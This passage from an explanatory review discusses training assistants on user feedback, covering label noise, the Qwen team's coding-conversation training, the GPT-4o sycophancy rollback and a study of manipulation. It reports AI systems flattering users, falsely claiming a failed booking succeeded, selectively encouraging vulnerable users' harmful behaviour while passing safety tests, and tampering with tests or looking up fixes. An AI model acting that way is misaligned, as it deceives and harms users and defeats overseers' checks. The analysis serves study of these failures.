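Peng and colleagues counted an ambiguous message as positive if it closely resembled a nearby message with positive feedback. This added 12,310 examples they would otherwise have discarded. Without these, their smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% on chat and from 75.6% to 73.6% on maths. They had checked only 20 such cases by hand, of which 18 fitted the assumption.

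Discarding items on which people disagree may not help training either. CharacterFlywheel had three annotators compare each pair of responses, then trained reward models on different versions of the labels. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, a model trained only on unanimous pairs was right 70.9% of the time. A model trained on one randomly chosen label for every pair, disputed or not, was right 71.0% of the time, and an untrained baseline 66.8%. Random disagreement in the training labels did almost no harm, but it mattered much more in the test labels. When the test used one random label per pair, the same two models scored 59.0% and 60.2%, hardly different from the baseline's 59.0%.

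A finished reward model can also abstain when its scores for two answers are close. On one test of paired answers, WildReward was right about 77–78% of the time overall, but 87% of the time on the half of the pairs with the largest score gaps. Abstaining is useful for a single choice between two answers, but it offers less protection in training, because an answer that exploits the reward model may outscore the other by an unusually large margin.

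### Complaints from software engineers

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the most favourable results so far, from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team collected conversations between senior Alibaba engineers and a coding assistant. An AI judge labelled 535,737 rounds, each a user's message and the assistant's complete response. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of users' messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

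For each message, the judge recorded what the engineer had expressed about the previous response and, separately, whether the criticism was fair. If the assistant had followed an instruction correctly and the engineer still rejected the result, the judge labelled the feedback negative but unreasonable. A single satisfaction label mixes up these two questions. The judge had to quote words from the message as evidence, under instructions that it was "better to miss than to mislabel".

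The judge rated only about 0.8% of the negative labels unfair. That may be because the users were experts, but the researchers had removed long tool outputs from the conversations, so the judge may have lacked evidence that the assistant was right. Even a small share can matter, as in WildReward, where correcting 0.3% of the labels greatly changed how the model scored refusals. The Qwen team also points out that 60.8% of rounds in failed conversations were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. This is weak support for the labels, because the same judge decided which conversations had failed.

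The team trained the assistant directly on the labelled conversations rather than training a reward model. They argue that a reward model would reduce users' varied intentions to a fixed approximation, which the assistant would learn to exploit as it improved, but they did not test this prediction. Their simplest method imitated every response but gave more weight to praised ones (1.2) and less to criticised ones. The table shows the average share of tasks solved on three software-repair benchmarks, which use automated tests to check whether each repair works.

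| Treatment of criticised responses | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full weight, as in ordinary imitation | 41.8% |
| Weight of 0.8 | 44.4% |
| Weight of 0.5 | 35.1% |
| Weight of 0 | 37.2% |
| Span-level KTO | 47.8% |

Slightly reducing the weight given to criticised responses helped, but a larger reduction did harm. The researchers conclude that these responses still contain useful code. That is plausible, since an engineer may reject a long piece of work over one mistake, but it doesn't explain why a weight of 0.5 did worse than leaving the responses out. Some of the variation may be chance, or the method may be too fragile to rely on.

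Their span-level method treats the assistant's response to each message as a unit, or span. Let *r* be the logarithm of how much more likely the assistant is to write that response than it was before training, and let *z* be a running average of *r* over all labelled responses. The loss is

praised response: −σ(β(*r* − *z*))

criticised response: −σ(−β(*r* − *z*)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. Training makes praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely, while the assistant simply imitates responses that drew neutral messages. Because σ flattens at both ends, a label that strongly contradicts what the model has learned has little influence, which should offer some protection against isolated labelling errors.

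The method beat both kinds of imitation on all five coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for ordinary imitation, and on an internal benchmark the figure rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Giving complaints less weight than praise made the results worse. Pushing too hard hurt performance here too. Doubling β lowered the average on the three repair benchmarks from 47.8% to 43.8%, and halving it lowered the average to 45.5%.

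This is good evidence that noisy feedback can improve an assistant, because automated tests rather than labellers measured the improvement. Liu and colleagues had got much weaker results from the same family of methods. The feedback itself most likely explains the difference. The engineers were experts doing real work, and 78% of their complaints concerned faulty execution or misunderstood requests. The results may not apply to conversations in which users complain about tone or ask for comfort.

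Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The Qwen team's assistant had less opportunity to exploit its labels because it learned from a fixed set of past conversations. The researchers recommend that the company keep collecting feedback on each new version, which would weaken that protection.

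### When users approve of the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

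Offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. The user trial was very unlikely to expose the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the model had been trained to maximise.

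OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company does not report what would have happened without the new reward. Still, the episode shows that better observers would not be enough, because these users had pressed the buttons themselves and nobody had to guess what they felt. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

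Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how badly such training could go wrong. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and within a few rounds of training the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

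In another setting, users talked about personal problems such as drug use, and some gave high ratings to a model that encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

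The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

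The users and their ratings were artificial, and the researchers designed the settings to reward manipulation. The results therefore show what such training can produce, but not how often this behaviour occurs in products. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Some evidence also comes from real people. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, most people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings regretted their decision. Williams and colleagues cite another 2024 study in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

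Checking the outcome addresses this more directly than improving the labels of the user's mood. Suppose a developer averages the reward in the best-of-16 example with an outcome check. The check tracks true satisfaction as well as the original reward does, but its errors are unrelated to whether the user looks satisfied. Choosing the best of 16 then raises true satisfaction by 1.44 standard deviations instead of 1.25, and the "looks satisfied" part by 0.72 instead of 1.25. A stricter option, which Han and colleagues suggest for future work, is to reward Love reactions only when a response is also helpful enough, so that charm cannot make up for an unhelpful answer.

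Assistants can also exploit outcome checks. The Qwen team found that coding agents rewarded for passing tests sometimes looked up the published fix or tampered with the tests. When the team filtered out badly designed tasks and monitored how the agents worked, the share of tasks solved by such tricks fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved without them rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

Checking that the ticket existed would have exposed the booking assistant's lie, but that check alone would not have exposed the assistant that talked the user out of going, because no one would have expected a ticket.
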